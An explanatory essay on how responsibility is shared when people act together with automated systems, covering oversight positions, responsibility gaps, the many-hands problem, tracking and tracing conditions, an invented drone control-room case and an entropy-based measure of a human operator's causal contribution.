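# Keeping people aware of their responsibility when they share actions with automated systems

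## What does it mean to share an action with a machine?

A hybrid action is one that people and machines produce jointly, so that neither side's contribution alone explains the outcome. Examples include driving a car that keeps to its lane by itself and approving a bank loan after reading a computed score. The person at the controls often contributes only a small part of the action. Engineers, managers and colleagues on other shifts contributed other parts, sometimes years earlier and in another country. Human oversight means that people monitor automated systems and correct them when something goes wrong. It depends on people understanding what they contribute and what they may have to answer for, which is hard when most of the action happens out of their sight.

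### Shared actions and shared judgements

The idea predates today's AI systems. Hanson (2009) argued in *Beyond the Skin Bag* that when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the student, the database, the hardware and the software carry out the search together, because it could not happen without all of them. He called this "extended agency", in contrast to the usual view that the student acts and the catalogue is a tool. He applied the same reasoning to driving a nail with a hammer, which makes the idea very broad. The definition of hybrid action above is narrower. It covers the catalogue search, because nobody can explain the result from the student's typing alone, but not the hammering, because the carpenter's swing explains nearly everything about where the nail goes.

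Kropp and Renner (2026) give a fuller case from child psychiatry in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. A boy who washes his hands compulsively is offered a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gives a gentle impulse when his stress rises. Resisting the urge to wash then takes considerable effort of his own. But the signal prompted that effort, engineers chose the sensors and the programming, and his therapists brought the device into the treatment. The therapists understand little of how the wristband processes its data, and it cannot detect its own malfunctions.

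Hanson thought that moral responsibility could belong to the whole combination of person and equipment. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, reject this for AI systems because a machine, they argue, cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. One can accept that people and machines can share actions without accepting Hanson's view of responsibility.

In a hybrid judgement, the person thinks by means of the machine's representations instead of judging independently of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) contrasts a judge with a surgeon. The judge reads a computed score for the risk of reoffending and weighs it alongside the law, the facts of the case and a personal impression of the defendant. The surgeon operates with an augmented-reality overlay, which projects scans and AI-generated tissue labels into the field of view, and sees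 tissue boundaries that would be invisible without it. Both take part in a hybrid action, but only the surgeon's judgement is hybrid. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means.

People can share an action with a machine to different degrees, and the degree can change over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who supervises an early-warning system and has slowly adopted its way of assessing risk, using it even when overriding an alert. This is a problem for oversight because a check on a system is most useful when it doesn't depend on how that system represents the situation.

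### Gates and switches

The usual phrase for a person's place in a hybrid action, "human in the loop", is a poor guide to what that person does. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, suggest that the loop may come from control theory, where a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to an early diagram of a remotely supervised robot, in which information flows from the sensors to a person and commands flow back. A loan decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. Methnani and colleagues widen the loop to a system's whole life cycle, including development, so almost anyone who ever worked on the system is in it. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase reassures the public while leaving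 open what the person does.

Baum and Laux replace the spatial distinction with a causal one. A human in the loop acts as a gate, meaning that the process needs their contribution before it can produce any output. A human on the loop acts as a switch, meaning that they can stop, change or override a process that otherwise runs to its output without them. To tell which is which, suppose the person walks away from the desk. If the outputs stop, the person was a gate. If the outputs continue, the person was a switch only if they could have intervened to prevent or change an output.

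A well-known scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if the human approves directly below one that gives the human a limited time to veto. The change to the dialogue box can be small, and on the scale the second design gives the machine just one step more authority. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, because an approval requirement is a gate and a veto window is a switch. If the supervisor falls asleep, the approval rule blocks every action, while the veto rule lets every action through.

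Someone may watch a system closely and decide to leave its output alone. If the output cannot take effect without their sign-off, the sign-off is a gate, even if it is routine. If the output can take effect without it, their decision not to intervene makes no causal difference to that output, although they would have intervened if it had been defective. When a person on the loop does step in and change the result, that result depends on them as much as if they had been a gate.

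Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about what the system is doing. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without reading is still a human in the loop. An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an automated system and intervene when needed. Baum and Laux add that overseers must be systematically prepared for this and in a position to reduce the risk substantially. Meaningful human control also requires more than a causal position. Among other things, the person must understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

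### Oversight during, after and before the action

People on the loop can influence a system during an action or after it. In what Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight, a person watches the action in real time, like an operator at a dashboard, and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews daily logs or weekly audits after the action and corrects how the system will behave from then on. The two modes differ in whether the person can intervene before an output takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. A clerk who checks a day's decisions in one batch before the office releases them is therefore exercising synchronous oversight.

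In anticipatory oversight, a person sets rules or limits for the system before it acts. The overseer judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable. Every design choice limits what a machine will later do, so Baum and Laux count limits as oversight rather than design only if they apply to a live process in a specific setting and if, while the system is in use, people can inspect how it behaves and revise the limits in response.

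In their example, a self-driving vehicle puts one person in several of these positions on a single trip. The vehicle needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no effective role while it happens. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within legal limits, the driver oversees it in advance. Whether this vehicle has a human in the loop therefore depends on the kind of decision. A driver who does not know which decisions need their confirmation and which go ahead without it will misjudge the effect of doing nothing.

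### Role, causal and moral responsibility

The word "responsible" is equally ambiguous. Porter and colleagues build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated several senses of the word. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI systems, relays questions that distinguish them: Whose duty was it to do something about this? What made this happen? Who is answerable for it?

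Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with an assigned position. A lifeguard has these duties even on a day when nobody swims. Porter and colleagues hold that a fairly assigned role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. *What's my role?* (2024) also lists problems in how roles are assigned: duties that nobody holds, that more than one party holds, or that nobody communicated.

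Causal responsibility is the difference a person's action actually makes to the outcome. To decide whether it made any difference, Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory that defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. For example, a spark, dry leaves and wind may together be enough to start a forest fire. If they would not be enough without the spark, the spark is a cause, and the same goes for the leaves and the wind. Many people can pass this test for the same event, but because it gives only a yes or a no, it does not measure how large each person's share was.

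A person is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to praise them, blame them or demand reasons from them for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, both dating back to Aristotle. The causal condition is that the person influenced what happened. The knowledge condition is that they did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues add a separate control condition, which is that the person's influence was voluntary, in the sense that they could practically have chosen not to be a cause.

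Someone who meets these conditions can fairly be asked why they acted as they did. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care others could expect. A nurse, for example, may owe an explanation for a dose without deserving blame for it. Neither being a cause of the outcome nor holding the relevant post is enough for blame. Legal liability follows its own rules, and people can be liable for things they did not cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

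### Actions that stretch over time and distance

Hybrid actions make the knowledge condition especially hard to meet, because the contributions to them can be far apart in time and space. Extended responsibility is responsibility for effects that occur later or elsewhere than one's own contribution, or that also depend on what others did at other times and places. A setting chosen last year can affect what a machine does today, and an approval given today can cause harm next month. An operator can steer a vehicle in another city, or approve a change that affects people the operator will never meet.

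A power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 showed both kinds of distance. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. To the extent that a car waited for an answer, whoever had to give it was acting as a gate, from a distance and with a queue of other requests.

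Waymo said it had established the confirmation processes behind the requests during early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale, as Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). A cautious rule may be a good choice for a small fleet, but this one had a different effect in a large fleet during a blackout. The staff who faced the backlog were working under a rule the company had chosen at an earlier stage.

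Kropp and Renner describe the general pattern as fragmentation, in which responsibility is split across tasks, people and time, and participants know less about one another when coordination is worse. Fragmentation is therefore partly an information problem, which better records and displays might ease.

### An invented example: the drone control room

Amazon is extending its drone delivery service to nearly 500 US cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*). In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. For higher-risk operations, the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The final rule was still under federal review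 on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

In an invented case, a supervisor in a control room oversees twelve delivery drones over a city 300 kilometres away. Her job resembles that of the FAA's flight coordinator. Drone 7 is approaching a customer's garden when the wind exceeds the limit for automatic flight. An alarm sounds and control passes to the supervisor, who has ten seconds to send the drone to another landing spot. If she does nothing, it lands wherever it is.

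| Who | Contribution | When and where | What the supervisor knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Set the default limits, including the wind speed that triggers a handover and the ten seconds for a reply | Two years ago, at a factory abroad | That the limits exist, but not how the engineers chose them |
| Colleague | Raised the threshold for the wind alert to reduce false alarms; an alert that used to come a minute before a handover no longer does | Three weeks ago, in the same control room | Nothing |
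| Previous shift | Left a note that drone 7 was drifting on approach | This morning, at the same desk | She has read the note, which mentions neither the wind nor the alert |
| Drone's software | Flew the route, corrected for the drift for several minutes, then handed over control | Just now, over the distant city | The alarm, the drone's position and its camera picture, but not the earlier corrections |
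| Supervisor | Picks another landing spot or lets the drone descend | In the next ten seconds, from 300 kilometres away | Which commands she can give, but not what lies outside the camera's view |

The supervisor receives two handovers, one from the previous shift and one from the drone. She is on the loop throughout, because the drone will land whether or not she answers. If the manufacturer had made it hover until she answered, she would be a gate. The colleague's change was a correction after the action for the flights that had produced the false alarms, and it is oversight before the action for today's flight. If the lost minute would have been enough to divert the drone safely, the colleague is also one of the causes of whatever happens next, and the supervisor doesn't know this.

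The supervisor's ten seconds may not be enough. An earlier version of Porter and colleagues' paper gave safely taking over an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds as an example of a duty too demanding to assign fairly. The current version drops the figure and calls only an instantaneous takeover unrealistic. Sending a drone a simple command may also take less time than steering a car through traffic. But she was watching twelve aircraft when the alarm sounded, and she has to work out what is wrong with drone 7 before she can choose where to send it.

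## Who is responsible when an action is spread over people, places and time?

Suppose drone 7 comes down in the customer's garden and injures a child. The supervisor had ten seconds and did not know that an alert was missing. The colleague who raised the alert threshold wanted fewer false alarms, and the manufacturer's engineers had never seen this garden or this city. Everyone involved contributed something and has some excuse. Philosophers have described two ways responsibility can go missing in such a case, known as the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands.

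### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine contributes to harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) restates his argument. People normally hold a machine's designers, or sometimes its owners or controllers, responsible for its errors because they control how it operates. Matthias thought this no longer seemed right for machines that learn from experience, since nobody specifically programmed them to act as they did. He thought society must either use such machines and accept that nobody will answer for some of what they do, or reject them and lose their conveniences.

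The argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* reports the reply that no gap arises where a device has only limited autonomy and remains under human control, as current wearable robots do. Somebody typed in Drone 7's wind threshold, so nothing the drone learned explains why it is so hard to say who should answer for the accident.

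When an action is spread over many people, the problem of many hands explains the difficulty of assigning responsibility better than the idea of a responsibility gap does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, in an article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it may be impossible to find one person who is responsible for the result, even if no machine is involved. In a responsibility gap, nobody could foresee or control what the machine did, whereas many hands may have plenty of foresight and control, divided among them. Better records of who did what, perhaps with numbers for how much each person contributed, can help with many hands but do little for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

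Either problem may tempt people to blame whoever was nearest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that blaming the user of a self-driving car for not preventing a crash is legitimate only if that person can be expected to foresee the danger and prevent it. If people typically lack the reaction speed and attention span to do so, the state would be condemning the user for a failure that was not theirs. Such a user would be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

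Distance in space and time makes it even harder to find the people responsible. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that earlier ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, because people's actions rarely affected anyone else. Modern technology extends those effects to strangers and later generations. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to find out about remote effects before they act, so they may have to answer for their ignorance. In *Doing Good with Technologies* (2011), Katinka Waelbers argued similarly about the people who develop and use particular technologies. Because technologies change how others act, she wanted these people to try to anticipate the changes. On this view, the colleague should have asked what else the wind alert was for, although asking would not have revealed this particular garden.

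### Tracking

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe the kind of control people must have over a machine to remain responsible for what it does. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see a person in trouble on the street and accept that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. The process that keeps them indoors does not respond to a reason they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both requirements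 to people and equipment together.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A test borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge makes this more exact. The test is to work out what would happen if the facts were different. For example, a weapon system whose job includes reporting whether children are near a target would have to report them if they were there and report none if they were not. Its behaviour must also depend on the reasons of the people behind it, so if the presence of children would lead the commander to call off the attack, the system must call it off.

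A good record does not prove that a system passes. In an example from machine-learning research, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got its answers right. But most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, and until then its users would have had no reason to doubt it.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules as the public authority defines them, even if its driver reads them differently. A system can also meet the condition when it is used to do wrong. If a commander wants the advantage an unlawful attack would bring, and so knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is tracking the commander's bad reasons and the commander is culpable. Changing a system's surroundings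 can help too. A car that cannot safely deal with cyclists may remain under control if it has a separate lane, and a drone that cannot recognise a child on a lawn could deliver only to fenced landing pads.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the condition is too strict. In Wood's example, a smart thermostat learns to keep an office at a temperature its owner finds comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and puts a visiting colleague with a medical condition at risk of falling ill. The thermostat did not respond to the owner's moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood holds that the owner still had control of it, even if the owner could change the setting only in the early morning. The problem was that the owner forgot about the visitor.

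Wood is surely right that the owner is responsible. But this may not refute the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that which reasons are relevant, and how reliably a system must respond to them, depend on the context. They expect more of a care robot facing a distressed patient than of a robot in a shop. An office thermostat might meet the condition by following the temperature its owner chose. This flexibility makes the condition hard to refute, but it also allows two people who accept the condition to disagree about whether a given machine meets it.

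### Tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the process be the person's own, becomes the tracing condition. The usual example is a drunk driver who causes an accident. When the crash happens, the driver may be too drunk to meet the conditions for responsibility. But they chose to drink knowing they would drive, so their responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

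Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to many people and to machines. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision. Pilots defer to these systems by default in split-second emergencies, but can override them. A pilot ought to check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether the cockpit will allow them to do what they may have to do. If they could have checked but did not, and the equipment then prevents them from avoiding a collision, their responsibility traces back to the missed check. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and the pilot did not, responsibility may trace back to that person.

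Designers therefore have a matching duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. In the control room, the supervisor could fairly be expected to ask at the start of her shift whether anyone had changed the alerts, provided the company gave her a way to find out.

Tracing succeeds only if at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of their role and the system's effects on the world.

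### The programmers and the commanders

One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases shows why the same person must meet both requirements. Nobody in the case intends to misuse an autonomous weapon. Its programmers are well aware of its limits, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that military commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon, and they overestimate what it can do.

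Together, these people have everything the tracing condition requires, since the programmers have the knowledge and the commanders have the sense of duty. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

A group can have both the knowledge and the sense of duty needed to stop a bad deployment and still not stop it, because somebody has to connect a particular limit of the weapon with a decision that is theirs to make. A programmer who hears of the plan knows that the weapon may fail but thinks its use is the commander's business. The commander would stop the deployment if there were a known danger, but doesn't know of one. Each relies on the other, and has some reason to. If a programmer explained the weapon's limits to the commander, the commander would have both the knowledge and the sense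 of duty. A programmer who came to see the weapon's use as partly their own responsibility would also have both, and so a reason to speak up.

To be responsible here, people must therefore be aware of their responsibility as well as know the machine. An organisation that treats this awareness as optional, something to cover in an introductory talk, may end up with a system that nobody controls in the relevant sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing is meant to do more than find someone to blame afterwards. It requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

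Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are inconsistent about the tracing condition. Their definition requires only that a person be in a position to understand that others may hold them responsible, but their discussion of the case requires that the person actually be aware of it. The programmers might well have met the looser requirement, if a moment's thought would have shown them that their silence mattered. They would then be negligent, and there would be no gap in responsibility. The looser wording seems right for deciding whom to blame after an accident, since people should not escape blame by never thinking about their role. The stricter wording is better suited to preventing accidents, because someone who could have realised their responsibility but didn't won't act on it.

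The programmers in this case understand the weapon well, so the gap in responsibility does not depend on machine learning or mysterious behaviour. A gap can arise just because many people are involved. Something similar could happen in the drone control room. Suppose the engineers know that ten seconds is enough for an operator watching one aircraft, and leave staffing to the delivery company. The supervisor knows that a safe landing is her job, and assumes somebody has tested whether ten seconds is enough for an operator watching twelve.

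### Proximal and distal reasons

In work on automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio divided the reasons that different people bring to bear on a system into proximal and distal ones. Distal reasons concern why a system follows a strategy, and proximal reasons concern how it carries the strategy out. A driver who wants to change lanes has a proximal reason, while a society's values and norms about road traffic supply distal ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place these reasons, and the people who hold them, on a scale by how close they are to the system's behaviour. Calvert (2025) summarises this work in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

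People at different points on the scale also have different means of control. Designers and regulators can explicitly revise a system, whereas drivers improve their control through training and experience. Calvert finds it striking that one framework for autonomous weapons includes no human agent besides the operator, although many other people can influence such a weapon.

In the control room, the supervisor's wish to divert drone 7 is a proximal reason. The colleague raised the threshold for a more distal one, to stop false alarms from distracting everybody. That reason was sensible and the system responded to it as intended, but this deprived the supervisor of the minute she needed to act on hers. So besides whether a system tracks human reasons in general, a user needs to know which of the rules around them serve someone else's purpose, because those rules may work against the user's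 own purpose at a bad moment. A person's closeness to the event also does not settle how much blame they deserve. The colleague, who acted three weeks earlier, could have prevented the problem more easily than the supervisor could.

### Do only people act and answer?

The argument so far has assumed that responsibility belongs to individuals. An individualist holds that only people act, that machines are things they use, and that only people can answer for the result. On this view, the supervisor should know what she can affect, what the likely consequences are and which duties she has, and act accordingly. This advice is clear, and it doesn't let anyone use the software as an excuse. It is weaker when many people contribute to an action, because each may act reasonably on what they know, and harm can still happen if nobody looks at how their contributions fit together.

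Hanson treats a person and their equipment as a single "extended agency" and argues that responsibility belongs to the combination. He agrees that only the humans in it can be aware of consequences and choose freely, but he points out that nobody can be responsible for a deed that never took place. If two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, the rescue would not have happened without the rope. Hanson infers that the rescuers and the rope are responsible for it together.

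The inference doesn't work. Nobody can be responsible for a deed that didn't take place, but it doesn't follow that everything needed for the deed shares in the responsibility. An individualist can say that the rope and the rescuers were all causes, but that only the rescuers were morally responsible. Hanson replies that this division requires knowing what each part did, which becomes impossible with systems that learn. He compares the problem to a person's character, since people hold someone responsible as a whole without first separating the influence of genes, childhood and impulse. The comparison captures the practical difficulty, but a person can explain and change what they do, while a drone together with its supervisor can do so only through the supervisor.

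Hanson's better argument is that responsibility grows with equipment. A girl learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and one day becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. She should be careful in all three situations, but her responsibility is far greater in the last. Hanson explains this by saying that she belongs to a different extended agency each time, but an individualist can explain it just as well by the harm she is able to cause. Either way, it is useful to advise users to know what they can do with the machine that they could not do alone, and to take precautions to match. The supervisor in charge of twelve aircraft over a city has to take the care that twelve aircraft require, even though all she does physically is move a mouse.

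Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, also describes AI as extending what people do, but distinguishes this view from the idea that humans and machines share responsibility. The account is teleological, meaning it explains actions by their purposes. An AI system must get its purposes from people. Its algorithms are means to those purposes, and its training data consist largely of things people wrote or did. People remain ultimately responsible for the purposes they set. On this account, users should therefore be able to see how the system's operation connects to their own purpose, and should watch for distortions from the data.

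This suits a case in which someone pursues a bad aim through a machine, or pursues a good aim but gets a bad result because the data are biased. It helps less with drone 7, where everyone shared the aim of a safe delivery and the harm came from how their choices combined. Purposes can also compete, as the colleague's and the supervisor's did, and Noller gives no rule for dividing responsibility between the people who set them.

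Kropp and Renner go further, arguing that responsibility arises in the relations among people and machines and cannot be attributed to separate actors. They use "co-agency" for the way people and machines jointly produce action. In the case of the boy's wristband, even the aims of the treatment develop partly through the device's use. The family learns from its signals which situations are stressful for him. If they then avoid those situations, they reinforce the anxiety the therapists are trying to reduce. No one would find this by examining the wristband, the boy or the therapists separately.

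But Kropp and Renner still give people a distinct role, because humans can deliberately change technology and none of the actors who authorise its introduction is an AI system. They recommend that therapists be able to assess a patient's progress with and without the sensor data, and to disregard the data when the situation calls for it. They also recommend that users keep the ability to decide independently, as pilots do by practising landing without the autopilot, and that users be able to recognise when to resist the automation and look for another solution.

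For someone at a desk, these positions are closer than they first appear. Even Hanson places awareness and choice in the human members, so only they can act on the advice. The relational accounts add that a person should know how their contribution changes what other people can do, which individualists tend to leave out. One can accept this and still hold that only people are responsible. The colleague who raised the threshold would have needed this knowledge, and a theory that made the drone a partner in responsibility would not have supplied it.

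### Does spreading responsibility dilute it?

When more people share responsibility, each can more easily leave it to someone else. Kropp and Renner concede this about their own account, writing that therapists, technicians and families may not feel ethically responsible because each assumes that other people or institutions will take responsibility. If their account leads people to assume this, it worsens the problem it describes.

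One reply is that adding people to an action need not reduce anyone's responsibility. Hanson describes two people who plan a murder. One lures the victim onto the road by provoking a chase, and his accomplice drives a car into the victim. Each needed the other's help, but both are responsible for the whole murder, and it would be absurd for either to claim only half of it. However, the two murderers know the plan and each other's part in it. The people around drone 7 lack this shared knowledge, and some of them may be less to blame because of what they could not know.

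Another answer is to specify who decides what. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human control over a weapon among three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the interface. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and may confine it to an area, a period or a category of target. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its engagements. No single actor bears all the responsibility, but states must specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Operators have in some ways the least control of the three, so earlier decisions have to make up for the operators' limits.

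Clear roles are better than a vague assurance that humans are in control, but the programmers and commanders had clear roles, and part of the trouble was that the programmers kept to theirs. Each person's duties must therefore include telling the next person what the system cannot do and checking whether they have understood. Kropp and Renner likewise recommend detailed maps of how the parts of a network affect one another, though they do not claim to have a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility. A person who has seen such a map can no longer assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. Some philosophers would guard against diluted responsibility differently, by holding people morally answerable even when they are not at fault.

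### Can decisions made before deployment be enough?

If responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice, perhaps nobody needs to watch the machine while it runs. This is most disputed for autonomous weapons. Some critics hold that a human must make a decision close in time to every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the legal scholar Mark Roorda argued NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough. In his view, commanders who follow these procedures will send out a weapon only where it can behave as they intend, and if a commander uses it elsewhere, responsibility clearly traces to that culpable decision.

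Wood defends a similar position for "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override after deployment. The people who deploy such a system can set limits on its use beforehand and tie each deployment to a particular human decision. The system then extends their will, so Wood calls it "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading". A rule requiring live supervision in every case would be a disguised ban on fully autonomous systems. Wood assumes that the people who develop and deploy these systems are acting in good faith and trying to obey the law.

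Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of this. Control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to be near the event in space or time. They object that Roorda takes existing procedures to be enough for any future weapon, when it is doubtful that commanders can satisfy the tracing condition under them. Drawing on the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to consider before deployment:

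- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular place
- whether the mission may call for closer human supervision
- whether anyone will be able to deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators or monitors are, if it has any

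Requiring a general to assess all this doesn't make the general able to do it. A legal obligation also can't ensure that commanders see the weapon's behaviour as their own. According to Just Security's article, no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an adversary who adapts, and conditions may change after deployment. The article sets a reasonable standard for commanders, who need not be able to program, just as nobody expects them to master the physics of bullets, but must thoroughly understand the risks of a particular system.

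Much of this dispute is about what people can know beforehand. When the surroundings are stable and the person who sets the limits understands the system's weaknesses, an early decision can preserve responsibility well, perhaps better than giving a tired operator a stop button. These conditions hold for the thermostat owner, but they may not hold for a commander using a new weapon in an unfamiliar city against an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon.

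An early decision also covers only the system the person decided about. The manufacturer may have chosen ten seconds believing that operators would get a minute's warning before any handover. When the colleague raised the threshold, operators lost that warning, so somebody who knew about the change needed to decide again whether ten seconds was enough.

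## How much does the human in the loop contribute to the outcome?

Whether ten seconds is enough for the drone supervisor depends partly on what she can add to the software's decision in that time. If she would nearly always let the drone land where it was already going, she has little effect on where drones land, whatever her job description requires. The legal test for causes gives only a yes or no, so it can't measure how much she contributes.

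Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss an earlier measure that allows for degrees of responsibility. If N other things, mainly other people's actions, would have to change before one person's action decided the result, that person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In a committee vote of three to two, each member of the majority scores 1. In a vote of five to nil, each member scores one third, because two others would have had to vote differently before any single vote mattered.

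This works for one known set of actions with a known outcome, but a designer needs to know in advance how much a person will contribute on average, across situations that nobody can predict exactly. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model for that purpose.

### Entropy and unique influence

The model measures causal responsibility using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can predict the toss. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and one that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty that remains about Z for someone who knows Y.

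Let Z be the action that the person and the machine end up carrying out. The person's share is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The automation variables include everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. The top of the fraction is how uncertain an outsider remains about the action after seeing all of these variables but not the person. The bottom is the uncertainty of someone who cannot see the machine either. Douer and Meyer assume no random noise inside the combined system, so anything the first outsider still cannot predict must come from the person. The value is 0 when the machine's variables completely determine the action and 1 when the action is statistically independent of them.

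Suppose a system recommends acting in half of all cases, and a person departs from its advice equally often whether it recommends acting or not acting. The person then also acts half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the person always follows the advice, an outsider who sees it can predict every action, and the measure is 0. If the person departs from the advice 20% of the time, an outsider who sees a recommendation to act knows the person will act with probability 0.8. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so the measure is 0.72. With 5% departures, the measure is about 0.29, already more than a quarter of its maximum.

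The measure captures a person's unique influence, not good judgement. Someone who follows the system's recommendation 50% of the time scores 1, because the recommendation doesn't help an outsider predict what they will do. Someone who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, because the outsider can predict them perfectly.

The score also ignores the stakes of each decision. In the same example, an overseer who overrides one recommendation in a thousand scores about 0.01, even if that override prevents a fatal crash. An overseer who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all correct scores 0, the same as one who approves them all unread. A low score is therefore a reason to ask what the person is there to do, but it doesn't prove that they are useless.

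### Ability and thresholds

Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to predict how often a person will depart from a machine's advice. The theory describes how people or devices tell a signal from noise that resembles it. In their example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and an operator decides whether to engage. The same mathematics applies to an inspector looking for faulty parts.

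Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Measurements of the two scatter around different averages, and d′ is the distance between those averages in standard deviations. With a d′ of 1, the measurements overlap heavily, and a detector that favors neither answer is right about 69% of the time, compared with about 87% for a d′ of 2.3. A detector also needs a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before it classifies something as a target. The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is, so an operator who considers hitting a civilian a very serious error should set it high.

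The model's ideal operator combines their own observation with the system's classification. They accept weaker evidence of a target when the system has indicated one, and demand stronger evidence when it hasn't. The better the system is compared with the operator, the further apart these two thresholds should be, and the less often the operator's own observation changes the result. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is very close to 0 once the system is more than three times as sensitive.

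When the operator and the system have equal ability, the operator's share in determining the outcome is 40% to 60% if both are good detectors and 60% to 80% if both are poor. The share is higher when both are poor because a poor system's advice adds little to what the operator can already see.

These results assume that the operator and the system's designers weigh errors the same way. If they don't, the operator should rely less on the system, even when it is the better detector. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% when they differ by more than a factor of ten.

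After the colleague in the drone control room raised the threshold for the wind alert, a drone could get closer to trouble without setting off an alert. The supervisor should then have relied less on the absence of alerts and more on her own checks. Douer and Meyer's ideal operator would do so, but that operator knows the system's sensitivity and threshold, and the supervisor did not know the threshold had changed.

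### Why gates and switches can score the same

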